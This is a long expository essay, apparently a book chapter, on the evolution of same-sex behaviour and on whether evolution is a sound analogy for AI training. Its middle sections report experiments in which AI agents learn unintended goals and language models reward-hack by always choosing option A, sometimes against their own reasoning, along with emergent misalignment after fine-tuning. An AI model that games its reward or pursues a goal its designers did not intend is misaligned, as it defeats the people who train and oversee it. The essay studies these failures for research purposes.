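The team explains same-sex behavior as a way of strengthening alliances. Males that mounted each other were more likely to back each other up in fights, and other research links strong alliances to more offspring in macaques. Dominance seems to matter less. In *Study shows same-sex behaviour is widespread and heritable in macaque monkeys*, Dunning reports that a male's social position did not predict whether he mounted others or was mounted.

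This is the best study of its kind, but it does not yet show that the behavior has a function. Males that get on well might both mount each other and fight side by side, without one behavior causing the other. To show that mounting leads to alliances, observers would have to find that alliances form or grow stronger after two males begin mounting. To meet the standard set by the ruffs and lizards, they would also have to show that males with more same-sex partners leave more young because of their alliances. So far, the researchers have found only a trend that could be due to chance.

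The behavior may also have a cost too small for the study to measure. The earlier models showed that selection acts on fertility differences of a fraction of a percent, which no study of 236 animals could detect. An outside researcher who spoke to Scientific American anonymously called it "fairly premature" to conclude that there is no cost, because sexual contact can spread parasites and disease. If the cost is close to zero, the behavior could persist without strengthening any alliance, much as Monk and colleagues suggested.

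The bonding hypothesis does not fit every primate. Grueter and Stoinski (2016), in *Homosexual Behavior in Female Mountain Gorillas*, tested whether sex between females served to reconcile them after fights, build friendships, express dominance or simply satisfy arousal. Among the social explanations, they found partial support for dominance and none for the others. This is roughly the reverse of the result for male rhesus macaques. Some researchers think sex between female Japanese macaques helps them reconcile after conflict. A University of Lethbridge thesis, *Female mounting in Japanese macaques*, instead proposes that females mount males as an adaptation and mount other females as a functionless by-product of it.

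### What comparisons across species can show

Another approach is to test whether same-sex behavior is more common in species where it ought to be useful. In *The evolution of same-sex sexual behaviour in mammals*, Gómez, González-Megías and Verdú (2023) searched the literature and found records of it in 261 species, about 4% of all mammals. The behavior should be more common in species that live in groups if it helps group members bond, and in species whose adults sometimes kill each other if it reduces violence. The researchers tested these predictions using the mammalian family tree, so that ten close relatives that had inherited the behavior from one ancestor would not count as ten separate cases.

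Gómez and colleagues report that same-sex behavior was more likely in social species, for both sexes. It was also more likely among males in species whose males kill other adults, but killing by females made little difference to same-sex behavior among females. The researchers had expected this contrast because females kill mainly to protect their young or food, not to compete for mates. They then compared several models of how the traits evolved. In the best-supported model, same-sex behavior tended to evolve after a lineage had become social. For males, though, that model had only 60% of the statistical support, and a model in which the two traits influenced each other had 40%.

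They also used the same tree to estimate which ancestors had the behavior. It was probably absent in the common ancestor of placental mammals but present in the common ancestor of humans and other great apes. In between, lineages gained and lost it many times. For mammals, this contradicts the proposal that same-sex behavior has been present since the beginning.

All of these results depend on how closely biologists have watched each species. Biologists have followed known individuals of 22 mammal species in ongoing long-term studies, and have seen same-sex behavior in more than 80% of those species, compared with 4% of all mammal species. Many of the species that Gómez and colleagues had to classify as lacking the behavior have probably not been watched closely enough, and each new record could push the behavior's estimated origin further back.

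Uneven observation can also create a correlation where none exists. If half of social species and half of solitary ones have the behavior, observers might notice it in 20% of the social species that have it, because groups are easy to find and watch, and in 5% of the solitary ones. The records would show it in 10% of social species and 2.5% of solitary ones, a fourfold difference with no biological cause. The link with killing has the same weakness, since people are likely to witness rare killings and same-sex mating in the same well-studied species.

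Gómez and colleagues tried to correct for this in several ways, such as adjusting for how much research each species had received and repeating the analysis with only well-studied species. Most of the results held up. But among the species whose overall behavior biologists know best, the coefficient linking sociality to male same-sex behavior was 0.10 and not statistically significant, compared with 1.04 to 1.70 in the other analyses. The link for females remained, as did the one between male same-sex behavior and killing. The evidence that group living favors same-sex behavior is therefore stronger for females than for males.

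In *Ecological and social pressures drive same-sex sexual behaviour in non-human primates*, Coxshall, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) narrowed the comparison to primates, a well-studied group. They compiled data on 491 species and found same-sex behavior in 59, or 12%. The Independent reports that it had occurred repeatedly in only 23 of these. The researchers then tested 15 features of each species' environment, life history and social life for links to the behavior, again allowing for shared ancestry.

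Same-sex behavior was more likely in species that lived in drier places, had less food and faced more predators. It was also more likely in species with large size differences between males and females, long lives, and complex, hierarchical societies. Coxshall and colleagues used structural equation modeling, in which researchers propose which factors might affect which others and then estimate the strength of each effect from the data. Social complexity had a direct effect, whereas environment and life history acted mostly through other factors. One reading is that hard conditions favor complex groups, whose members need ways to manage their relationships.

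Same-sex behavior was more common in primate species whose males and females differ more in body size. This counts against indiscriminate mating as the explanation in primates, because in Lerch and Servedio's model, animals should be least likely to confuse the sexes when they look most different. The link with longer lifespans does fit the model, since one wasted mating matters less to an animal that will have many more chances.

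But the arrows in such a diagram come from the researchers' assumptions, and the data cannot confirm that they point the right way. The 59 species may also be the easiest to observe. A large monkey in a big group in open, dry country is far easier to watch than a small nocturnal one in a forest canopy. Even perfect records would leave the behavior's function uncertain, because animals in complex groups meet other adults of their own sex all day and so have more chances for sexual contact, useful or accidental. Coxshall told Mongabay that researchers would need to test further hypotheses species by species.

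### From occasional behavior to lasting orientation

Sex between male macaques would explain little about men who are attracted only to men, even if it does turn out to strengthen alliances and raise reproduction. A macaque that mounts other males between matings with females loses almost no fertility, so there is no large loss to explain. Clive's thesis concluded that few if any of the males were likely to be exclusively interested in their own sex.

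Several researchers distinguish same-sex behavior in animals from human sexual orientation. Gómez and colleagues define same-sex behavior as temporary contact or courtship and write that their findings cannot be used to infer how human sexual orientation evolved. Coxshall and colleagues warned against extrapolating from the primates they studied to human societies. Paul Vasey, who led the Samoan research on helping relatives, makes the same point about models of indiscriminate mating in Scientific American's *When Same-Sex Mating Makes Reproductive Sense*.

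In their article on the macaques, Clive and colleagues point out that same-sex behavior lowers fertility in humans but apparently not in macaques, and suggest that social factors unique to humans might be responsible. A simpler explanation is that the human average includes people who have sex only with their own sex, and who have the fewest children, while the macaque average includes few such animals or none. The genome studies also showed that occasional and exclusive same-sex behavior in humans involve largely different genetic variants.

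The primate studies are more relevant to bisexual behavior. Savolainen suggested to Live Science that same-sex behavior may have benefited our ancestors as it seems to benefit macaques. If so, some same-sex attraction in humans was never a departure from what selection favored. But researchers would have to find the benefit in people, and the human evidence so far points to risk-taking in heterosexual carriers rather than alliances.

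### Rams that court only males

Domestic sheep are a much closer parallel to exclusive orientation. When researchers let rams choose between males and females, about 8% consistently court other males, according to Roselli, Larkin and colleagues (2004), in *The volume of a sexually dimorphic nucleus*. Most rams in the same tests choose females, so the difference reflects preference rather than a shortage of partners.

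Sheep also differ from wild animals in that they have designers, their breeders, whose goal we know without inferring it from the animal's anatomy or its ancestors' behavior. Breeders keep rams to sire lambs, so a ram that ignores ewes is useless to them. The ram's preference is a failure by the breeders' standard, yet it persists.

Roselli and colleagues examined a cluster of cells in a region of the hypothalamus that helps control male sexual behavior. They found that the cluster was larger in rams than in ewes, and about twice as large in rams that preferred ewes as in rams that preferred males. On its own, this doesn't show that the smaller cluster causes the preference, because the animals were adults and years of different sexual behavior might have altered their brains.

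Work on development makes a cause before birth more plausible. OHSU's *Roselli Lab* explains that testosterone from a male fetus's own testes makes the cluster larger in males. If a fetus produced less testosterone, or if something interfered with its action, the cluster might stay small and the ram might be predisposed to court males. The laboratory is still testing this hypothesis. If it is right, it would explain how a ram comes to prefer males, but not why the preference has persisted through thousands of years of breeding.

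If rams' preference for males were as heritable as human orientation seems to be, its survival would be surprising. In a rough calculation using the liability threshold model, with a heritability of 30% and no lambs from rams that prefer males, the share of such rams would fall from 8% to 4% in about 20 generations, or 60 to 80 years. Over the roughly 10,000 years since people domesticated sheep, it would fall far below 0.1%, unless new mutations kept replacing the variants that selection removed.

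So either the preference is much less heritable than that, or something offsets the loss. If heritability is close to zero, the cause must be chance events in the womb or how lambs grow up, and breeders could not remove the preference by choosing the right parents. Alternatively, the genes involved may help other sheep reproduce, and breeders might have unknowingly favored them. A breeder who kept the daughters of the most fertile ewes could spread a variant that also made some of their sons prefer males. The flock would still become more productive, because more fertile ewes produce more lambs every year, while one ram can serve 30 or more ewes, so a few lost rams are easy to replace.

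This version of sexual antagonism should be easier to test in sheep than in people. Breeders record parentage and count lambs, many rams have half-brothers by the same sire, and researchers can decide which animals mate. If the preference for males is heritable, it should be more common among the half-brothers of rams that court males than among other rams. If the same genes raise the fertility of ewes, the sisters of those rams should have more lambs than other ewes in the same flock.

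## AI experiments in which the designer's goal is known

Sheep breeders know what they want from a ram, but they can't raise the same ram a hundred times to see how often it turns out differently. AI researchers can do something close to that by training as many copies of a system as they can afford. They also choose the goal and control what the system encounters in training. When it behaves unexpectedly, they can compare its behavior with the goal they chose.

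### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. They trained an agent (an AI system that chooses actions) on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

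The failure rate is hard to interpret because an agent that only runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right. They think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid hazards, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline and found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see the coin would have, so the coin may have weakly influenced its behavior.

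Another experiment tested whether the agent had learned to go right or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. In levels with a wall it could pass through, the agent kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible, so one round of training had produced two different wrong goals in the same system.

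Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. But small variations do not always work. In a maze game, the researchers trained some agents to find cheese in the top right corner and others to find it anywhere in a region around that corner. The agents still used the corner as a guide unless the region was quite large.

Armstrong and colleagues tried asking a person instead. Their algorithm examined test levels without receiving any reward there and constructed two goals, corresponding to getting the coin and going right. Both fit the original training equally well, so a person had to choose between them, using two pictures of success. After further training toward the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels.

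In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines. The same behavior would be a success if the designer wanted it to collect yellow objects.

### A wrong goal or a lack of ability

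Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set three conditions to distinguish a misgeneralized goal from incompetence. In the new situation, the system must be capable of the intended task, its behavior must not fit that task, and its behavior must fit some other goal. They count a system as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would make it perform the task well. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or desire to pursue it.

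One of their agents had to visit colored spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of ability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

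A wrong goal can also develop when training contains evidence against it. In another game, an agent gained points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could collect shields for protection, but the shields themselves earned no points. Shah and colleagues trained it in games of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, it went on collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and so collected fewer apples than it could have. Valuing shields too highly had lowered its score only slightly in the short games, so training had not corrected the error.

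*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the problem. If an intended goal and an unintended one make the same behavior optimal in every training environment, training may produce a system that pursues the unintended goal elsewhere. Observing the system during training cannot rule this out.

### Ambiguous training in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) created a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school math problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on them with the correct answer always at option A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but a model could earn the same reward by solving the problem or by choosing A.

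They then shuffled the options. A small Qwen2.5 model that had trained on shuffled options got 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. The same model trained with the correct answer always at A got 26% right, about what guessing would achieve, and chose A 99% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not rely on the shortcut. All the models in the study are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these rates provide little evidence about current systems.

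The models wrote out their reasoning, which helps show whether they could still do the math. For one model, an AI judge found that on 66% of questions the reasoning supported the correct answer but the final choice was wrong. A simpler check, which looked only at the final number in the reasoning, put the figure at 19%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both checks found cases where the model worked out the correct answer and then chose another.

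Mishra and colleagues also asked models to choose between a harmful option and honest work. The most affected model chose the harmful option 84% of the time when it was A and never when it was B, so the model favored the letter A, at least on this one question. An observer who saw only the first version might have concluded that training had made the model favor harm.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested whether earlier training could determine which goal a model learns from ambiguous examples. Their models chose ships for trading routes. One group first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both groups then trained on the same 8,192 examples, in which the two goals always led to the same choice. When the goals later conflicted, the first group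 followed the charter 90% of the time and the second maximized profit 92% of the time.

The researchers repeated this training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favored the opposite goal. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the charter-trained models, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the profit-trained models. In conversation, the charter-trained models still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as much as before, so asking a model about its goal can be a poor test of what it will do. Whether the drop in charter-following counts as repair or damage depends on whether the designer wanted the models to seek profit or follow the charter.

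Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can also change a model's behavior in areas the examples do not cover. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained models to give unsafe medical advice, and the models also gave unsafe advice on subjects such as home repairs. Across five models, the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject largely predicted the rate in other subjects. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. It differs from the CoinRun failure because the training examples were themselves unsafe. The effect may be less robust than it looks, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor features of the training data.

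### A hundred copies of one model

Training can also produce different results when the goal, examples and method are the same. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of a small added component that gave the final answer, both set at random.

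On a standard test, all the copies scored within about one percentage point of each other. McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A model that used it would wrongly conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. The table shows how many answers the copies got right.

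| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentence turned into an active one | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50% on the last three tests. The copies differed greatly in what they had learned, but the standard test did not show this. Agreement between copies did not indicate success, because they agreed closely on passive sentences and nearly all their answers were wrong. The CoinRun failure was also consistent across random seeds.

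McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different settings of the network fit the training data equally well, so which one training reaches depends on small accidents. Later research supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a 2022 analysis of the same 100 copies found that the ones relying on the shortcut and the ones using sentence structure lay in separate regions of possible settings.

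Identical twins with different orientations also show that very similar starting points can lead to different outcomes. In the BERT experiment, we can say which copies are wrong because the meaning of the sentences determines the correct answer. With the twins, we cannot tell from the difference alone whether either outcome is an error.

Some apparent differences between training runs are only noise in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another task. For the smaller size, error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points reflected real differences in performance. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all the variation was real.

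Other studies show that the effect of the seed depends on the task and the model:

- *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models and found them highly consistent, apart from a few outliers.
- Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that runs with different seeds grew apart partway through training. Larger models later became more alike again, but smaller ones did not.
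- On an addition task in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), runs tended either to succeed or to fail, so their average score described neither group well.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in one case of emergent misalignment. They found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but was better aligned elsewhere.

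### When answers ought to vary

In all these experiments, researchers wanted one correct behavior. For some uses, though, a model should give different answers on different occasions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Sorensen and colleagues (2024), calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. Suppose 60% of that population would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no. To meet the specification, the model has to answer yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time. A model that always answers yes fails because it leaves out 40% of the population, even though it gives the most popular answer.

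Sorensen and colleagues note that such a model would also reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and that random variation is undesirable where developers need tight control. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that designers have to decide whose views count, perhaps those of all users, a local community or experts, and that opinions change over time. Two designers who want distributional pluralism could therefore disagree about whether a given set of answers achieves it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) says that many researchers have measured how far models depart from a distribution of human values, but few have tried to train models to match one.

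Most recent work on variety in AI answers has looked for a lack of it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give such similar answers to open-ended requests that they threaten human creativity in the long term. In its best-known example, it reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined this evidence and did not find the two clusters. They also objected to the original paper's comparison of answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Under a stricter comparison, some excess similarity remained, and better prompts reliably increased variety. They leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. Comparing the models'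 answers with those of many people given the same request would test more directly whether the models vary too little.

Even then, the right amount of variety would depend on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) divides requests into eight types, four of which appear below.

| Request | What should vary |
|---|---|
| Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
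| Name one Spanish-speaking country | The country, among correct answers |
| Find how many divisors 196 has | The method, but not the answer |
| Tell a riddle | The creative content |

A model that always answers "Mexico" gets the first request right but gives too little variety for the second. Jain and colleagues found that models often compared time to a river. When they told the models what kind of variety a request called for, the answers covered 1.6 to 3.5 times as much area on a map of their meanings.

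Measuring variety also requires knowing which differences matter. In a small study, people judged whether pairs of answers differed meaningfully. Their judgments correlated strongly with those of AI judges given the kind of difference that mattered for each task (0.90 to 0.94), and less strongly with a count of different words (0.63).

### The same answers under different goals

Suppose 100 copies of a model answer a yes-or-no question, 60 with yes and 40 with no. If the question is whether one sentence follows from another, at least 40 copies are wrong. If the question is a matter of opinion, and the designer wants the copies to match a population that splits 60 to 40, the variation is correct and 100 identical answers would be a failure. The counts are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell whether the variation is a defect or a requirement without knowing what the designer wanted.

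A record of what training rewarded does not always settle this either. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins and similar creatures unusually often. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins. The company found that the reward meant to encourage this playful personality tended to favor answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the training datasets it examined. The habit had also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, where that reward did not apply.

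An outsider could have worked out from the training records that the reward favored goblins, but not that OpenAI hadn't intended this. Only the people who set the goal could confirm that, and nobody set a goal for natural selection.

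## What natural selection's goal is, and whether humans depart from it

Many writers on AI describe natural selection as having a goal, usually inclusive fitness, and say that humans have departed from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely heavily on a comparison between natural selection and AI training in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that selection favored reproduction but produced humans who want other things, so an AI system may also end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. If they describe humans correctly, same-sex orientation could be another departure, but only if selection has a goal.

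### Sweetness without sugar

AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Selection favored those who enjoyed the taste of sugar, but did not give them a desire for energy itself. The difference hardly mattered until people learned to make sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. India's World's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds the more familiar example of birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. A system trained to win people's approval might, with enough power, drug them so that they express happiness.

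Soares made the claim about humans more precise in an earlier essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He asks readers whether they would agree to die if something then used their atoms to spread their genes as widely as possible. Anyone who cared only about fitness would agree. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved into silicon bodies and no longer had genomes. Most parents would presumably still love them, which suggests that they care about the children, not the genes.

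Soares is right about this, but it applies to everyone. A heterosexual man who wants a wife and two children does not want copies of his genes any more than a gay man does. The book's argument therefore gives no reason to single out same-sex orientation.

### Counting the whole species

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, draws the opposite lesson from human history in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He measures success by how many copies of a species' genes exist, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape. Individual failures don't trouble him, because in many species only a few individuals ever reproduce, and selection works by trying out many variations at once. He also argues that if intelligence tended to turn brains away from reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of earlier intelligent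 species that died out. But the lack of ruins is weak evidence, because we would also find none if no other species had become that intelligent.

A critic writing as TekhneMakre replied that selection raises a variant's share of the population, not its total number of copies. Suppose that half of a population has just enough children to replace itself, while the other half carries a variant that gives it 10% more. If the carriers also use up so much food that everyone's births fall by 20%, the variant's share rises from 50% to about 52% in one generation, while the population shrinks by 16%.

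Cannell objected that a variant could then succeed perfectly by taking over a species, even if it reduced that species from a million members to ten. His critics accepted this, because nothing in selection prevents extinction. He also argued that selection acts between groups and between species, which is true, but the earlier models showed that selection within groups usually outweighs it. The critics therefore have the stronger argument.

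The two continued in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. TekhneMakre argued that the test is whether people could have had more children if they had tried, and pointed out that few men are interested in donating sperm. Cannell answered that selection makes no distinction between a person who dies young and one who decides against children. By the end, TekhneMakre had stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution does not plan and has no preferences about the future. TekhneMakre proposed two terms instead:

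- An agent is "values-misaligned" if another agent made it and it then tramples on its maker's goals.
- An agent is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected for one thing and the agent tries to achieve another.

Under these definitions, nobody can be values-misaligned with evolution, but almost everyone, whatever their orientation, is selection-misaligned. TekhneMakre's exceptions are people such as Donald Cline, an American fertility doctor who secretly used his own sperm to make patients pregnant.

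### Fitness as a measurement

Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, rejects the premise that evolution optimized humans for fitness. In his main example, a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, and 60% of their copies of a color gene are the pale variant. The breeder lets all the moths with two pale copies breed, along with three quarters of those with one and half of those with none. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the pale variant leaves 45 copies for each original copy, and the dark variant leaves 32.5.

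Those two numbers are the variants' fitness, and they measure how strongly the breeder was selecting for paleness. The calculation would be the same if birds did the selecting by eating the moths they could see. *Concepts of fitness and selection* compares four definitions of fitness and similarly concludes that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each one, and that biologists could state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

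The traits that selection favors also change. Dark moths did better than pale ones when soot blackened English cities, and worse once the air was cleaner. Some bacteria make a toxin and its antidote, which helps them compete until every surviving rival is immune. Selection then favors bacteria that no longer make the toxin, and later those that make neither, after which the toxin becomes useful again.

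Sotala doubts that contraception marks a sharp break either. People limited their families long before modern contraceptives, sometimes by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have had smaller families than farmers, who find them useful. People have always weighed their desires for sex, children and other things against each other. On this view, a couple who stop at one child because children are expensive are behaving much as their ancestors did.

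A defender of the analogy can describe selection's target so that it never changes. Selection favored dark moths on sooty trees and pale moths on clean ones, so it always favored matching the background. If we extend this description to every trait and environment, the target becomes "whatever spreads genes here", which is fitness again. Describing the target as changing or as constant predicts the same changes in gene frequencies, so no experiment on moths could show which description is right.

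For same-sex orientation, Sotala's description is more useful because it leads to questions researchers can investigate. Selection almost certainly favored attraction to the other sex. The family and genome studies have tried to find out whether selection also favored the variants that make same-sex attraction more likely and, if so, for which of their effects.

### How genes shape what brains pursue

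The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who cowrote the earlier paper on mental disorders with Keller, compares the relationship between genes and brains to the one between people and AI systems. Genes cannot perceive or plan, but they can influence what an animal finds rewarding or unpleasant, and the animal learns from those experiences. Animals that found the wrong things rewarding left fewer descendants, so after more than 500 million years most animals pursue food, safety and mates fairly effectively. Miller concludes that genes have aligned brains rather well.

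Miller thinks an animal that tried to maximize its fitness directly would do worse. The results of choosing a mate may not be clear for years, and many invertebrates die before they see their offspring, so they could not learn from those results. This argument is a good reply to the claim that humans are badly designed because they care about sex and children instead of fitness, but it does not answer the worry about what happens when the environment changes, which is the point of the sucralose example.

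Miller is also cautious about the lesson for AI. The animals alive today descend from the few that succeeded, after an enormous number of deaths and extinctions. AI developers cannot risk failing that often. But selection uses trial and error on easy problems too, so the number of failures is weak evidence of how hard this problem is.

Miller lists sex between males, along with choosing a mate of the wrong species, among the errors in mate choice that would prevent an animal from passing on its genes. Miller also mentions male primates that let other males mount them to defuse aggression. Sex between males could be a mistake for a male that never mates with females and a useful tactic for one that does.

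### Criticism of the book's comparison

Several critics of the book accept that humans want things other than fitness but deny that this tells us much about AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think AI training more closely resembles human learning, which is often predictable. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) had already criticized the comparison between evolution and AI training.

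This is the most important difference between the two processes, but it does not remove the danger. Training adjusted every connection in the CoinRun agent, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. The difference matters a great deal for human sexuality because the genome can only influence how a brain learns whom to desire, as Alexander argued in the essay on fetishes. Some variation in the result is therefore unsurprising.

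The forum essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* takes this further. It argues that no genome could guarantee that every adult, in any surroundings, will want something as abstract as fitness, so evolution's failure to produce such adults is weak evidence about whether AI developers will succeed. The essay accepts only the weak conclusion that a process can select by one criterion and produce something with other goals. A reader replied that people have far more children than they would by chance and far fewer than they could, and thought that whether this counts as aligned or misaligned is a matter of interpretation.

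Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that evolution had no engineer to pause it, test the results and make changes. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the economist Robin Hanson objects that the book's argument would apply equally to human descendants whose values change through selection or culture. Both objections concern what will happen with AI and do not challenge the claim about humans.

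Critics also disagree about the examples. Falk Lieder, commenting in January 2026 on a forum copy of Hanson's review, argued that people's liking for sucralose was predictable, because brains detect useful things such as sugar by checking a few features, and a new substance with the same features should fool them. Erich Grunewald replied that this argument doesn't explain peacocks' tails, or why people play chess and become monks. It doesn't explain same-sex orientation either, since neither sex is new to the species.

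*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* objects that if evolution had a goal, it was reproduction, and eating calories was only a means to it. Where food is plentiful, too much sugar leads to obesity, which reduces fertility, so replacing sugar with sucralose may bring people closer to the goal. Whether it raises fertility is an empirical question, but the example shows how easily an observer can mistake a means for the goal and then judge behavior that serves the goal to be a failure.

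Treating heterosexual sex as evolution's goal could be the same mistake. Correcting it does not show that same-sex orientation is an evolutionary success, because an exclusive same-sex orientation also lowers reproduction. The remaining question is whether anything makes up for that loss, and for whom.

### One man judged by five measures

In a hypothetical example, a gay man has 0.4 children on average instead of 2, and his help lets his full siblings raise two more children than they otherwise would. He carries a variant that raises the chance of being gay from 3% to 3.3%, and heterosexual carriers have 0.3% more children than other heterosexual people. The table leaves his help out of the calculation for the variant.

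| What we judge | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The gene variant | Average number of children among all carriers | 0.05% more |
| The man | His own children | 1.6 fewer |
| The man and his relatives | His inclusive fitness | A loss equal to 0.6 of a child |
| His parents' family | Number of grandchildren | 0.4 more |
| The species | Total population | No visible effect |

In this example, the man's life is a success for the variant and the family but a failure for him. The example's numbers are invented, and the real evidence is less favorable. In the Javanese survey, extra help accounted for only 0.5 more nieces and nephews. With that figure, the parents in the example would have 1.1 fewer grandchildren. It is well documented that men like him have fewer children of their own, but nobody has shown whether carriers of variants linked to exclusive same-sex attraction have, as a whole,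 gained or lost.

The variant's average across all its carriers is the most relevant measure for explaining why the trait persists. Cannell's measure, population size, is the least useful. There are more than eight billion people despite contraception, achondroplasia and many fatal inherited diseases, so none of these counts as a failure by that measure, and we can't use it to determine whether same-sex orientation is one.

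Even the most relevant measure of a genetic variant's success does not establish a person's purpose. A man's lack of children does not become part of his purpose because a variant he carries succeeds in other people, and he would not be defective if it failed. Calling a trait defective requires an account of what the trait is supposed to do.

### What a trait is for

Philosophers have tried to give such an account without assuming a designer. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the best-known one in the 1980s. On their "selected-effects" account, a trait's function is whatever selection favored it for doing. The nose's function is to warm and filter air, not to hold up spectacles, even if it does that well.

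Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, compare the main definitions of a selected-effect function. Neander defines a trait's function as what earlier traits of its type did that both raised the inclusive fitness of an organism's ancestors and caused selection to favor the genes behind the trait. Millikan's definition requires that the trait be copied from earlier ones and exist today partly because of what they did. A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Millikan's example is sperm, almost none of which fertilize an egg.

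For same-sex orientation, the answer depends on which trait we ask about. Sexual attraction in general presumably functions to bring men and women together to have children, and it does not do this in an exclusively gay person. But if selection also favored attraction for strengthening bonds between adults, it could perform that function in a gay couple.

Same-sex orientation has a function only if selection favored it for something it does, such as making people help their relatives. If it is a side effect of genetic variants that benefit other people who carry them, it has no function, just as sickle-cell disease has none. The evidence so far does not establish a function.

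The definitions also differ in how much selection they require. Paul Griffiths, a coauthor of the comparison, proposed in 1993 that an effect of a trait is a function if we must mention it to explain how common the trait is now. If the Javanese estimate is right, and help to relatives offsets a fifth of the lost reproduction, the trait would be disappearing more slowly than it would without that help. Helping relatives could then count as a function under Griffiths's definition. It would not count under Neander's, because a benefit that small could not have caused selection to favor the genes.

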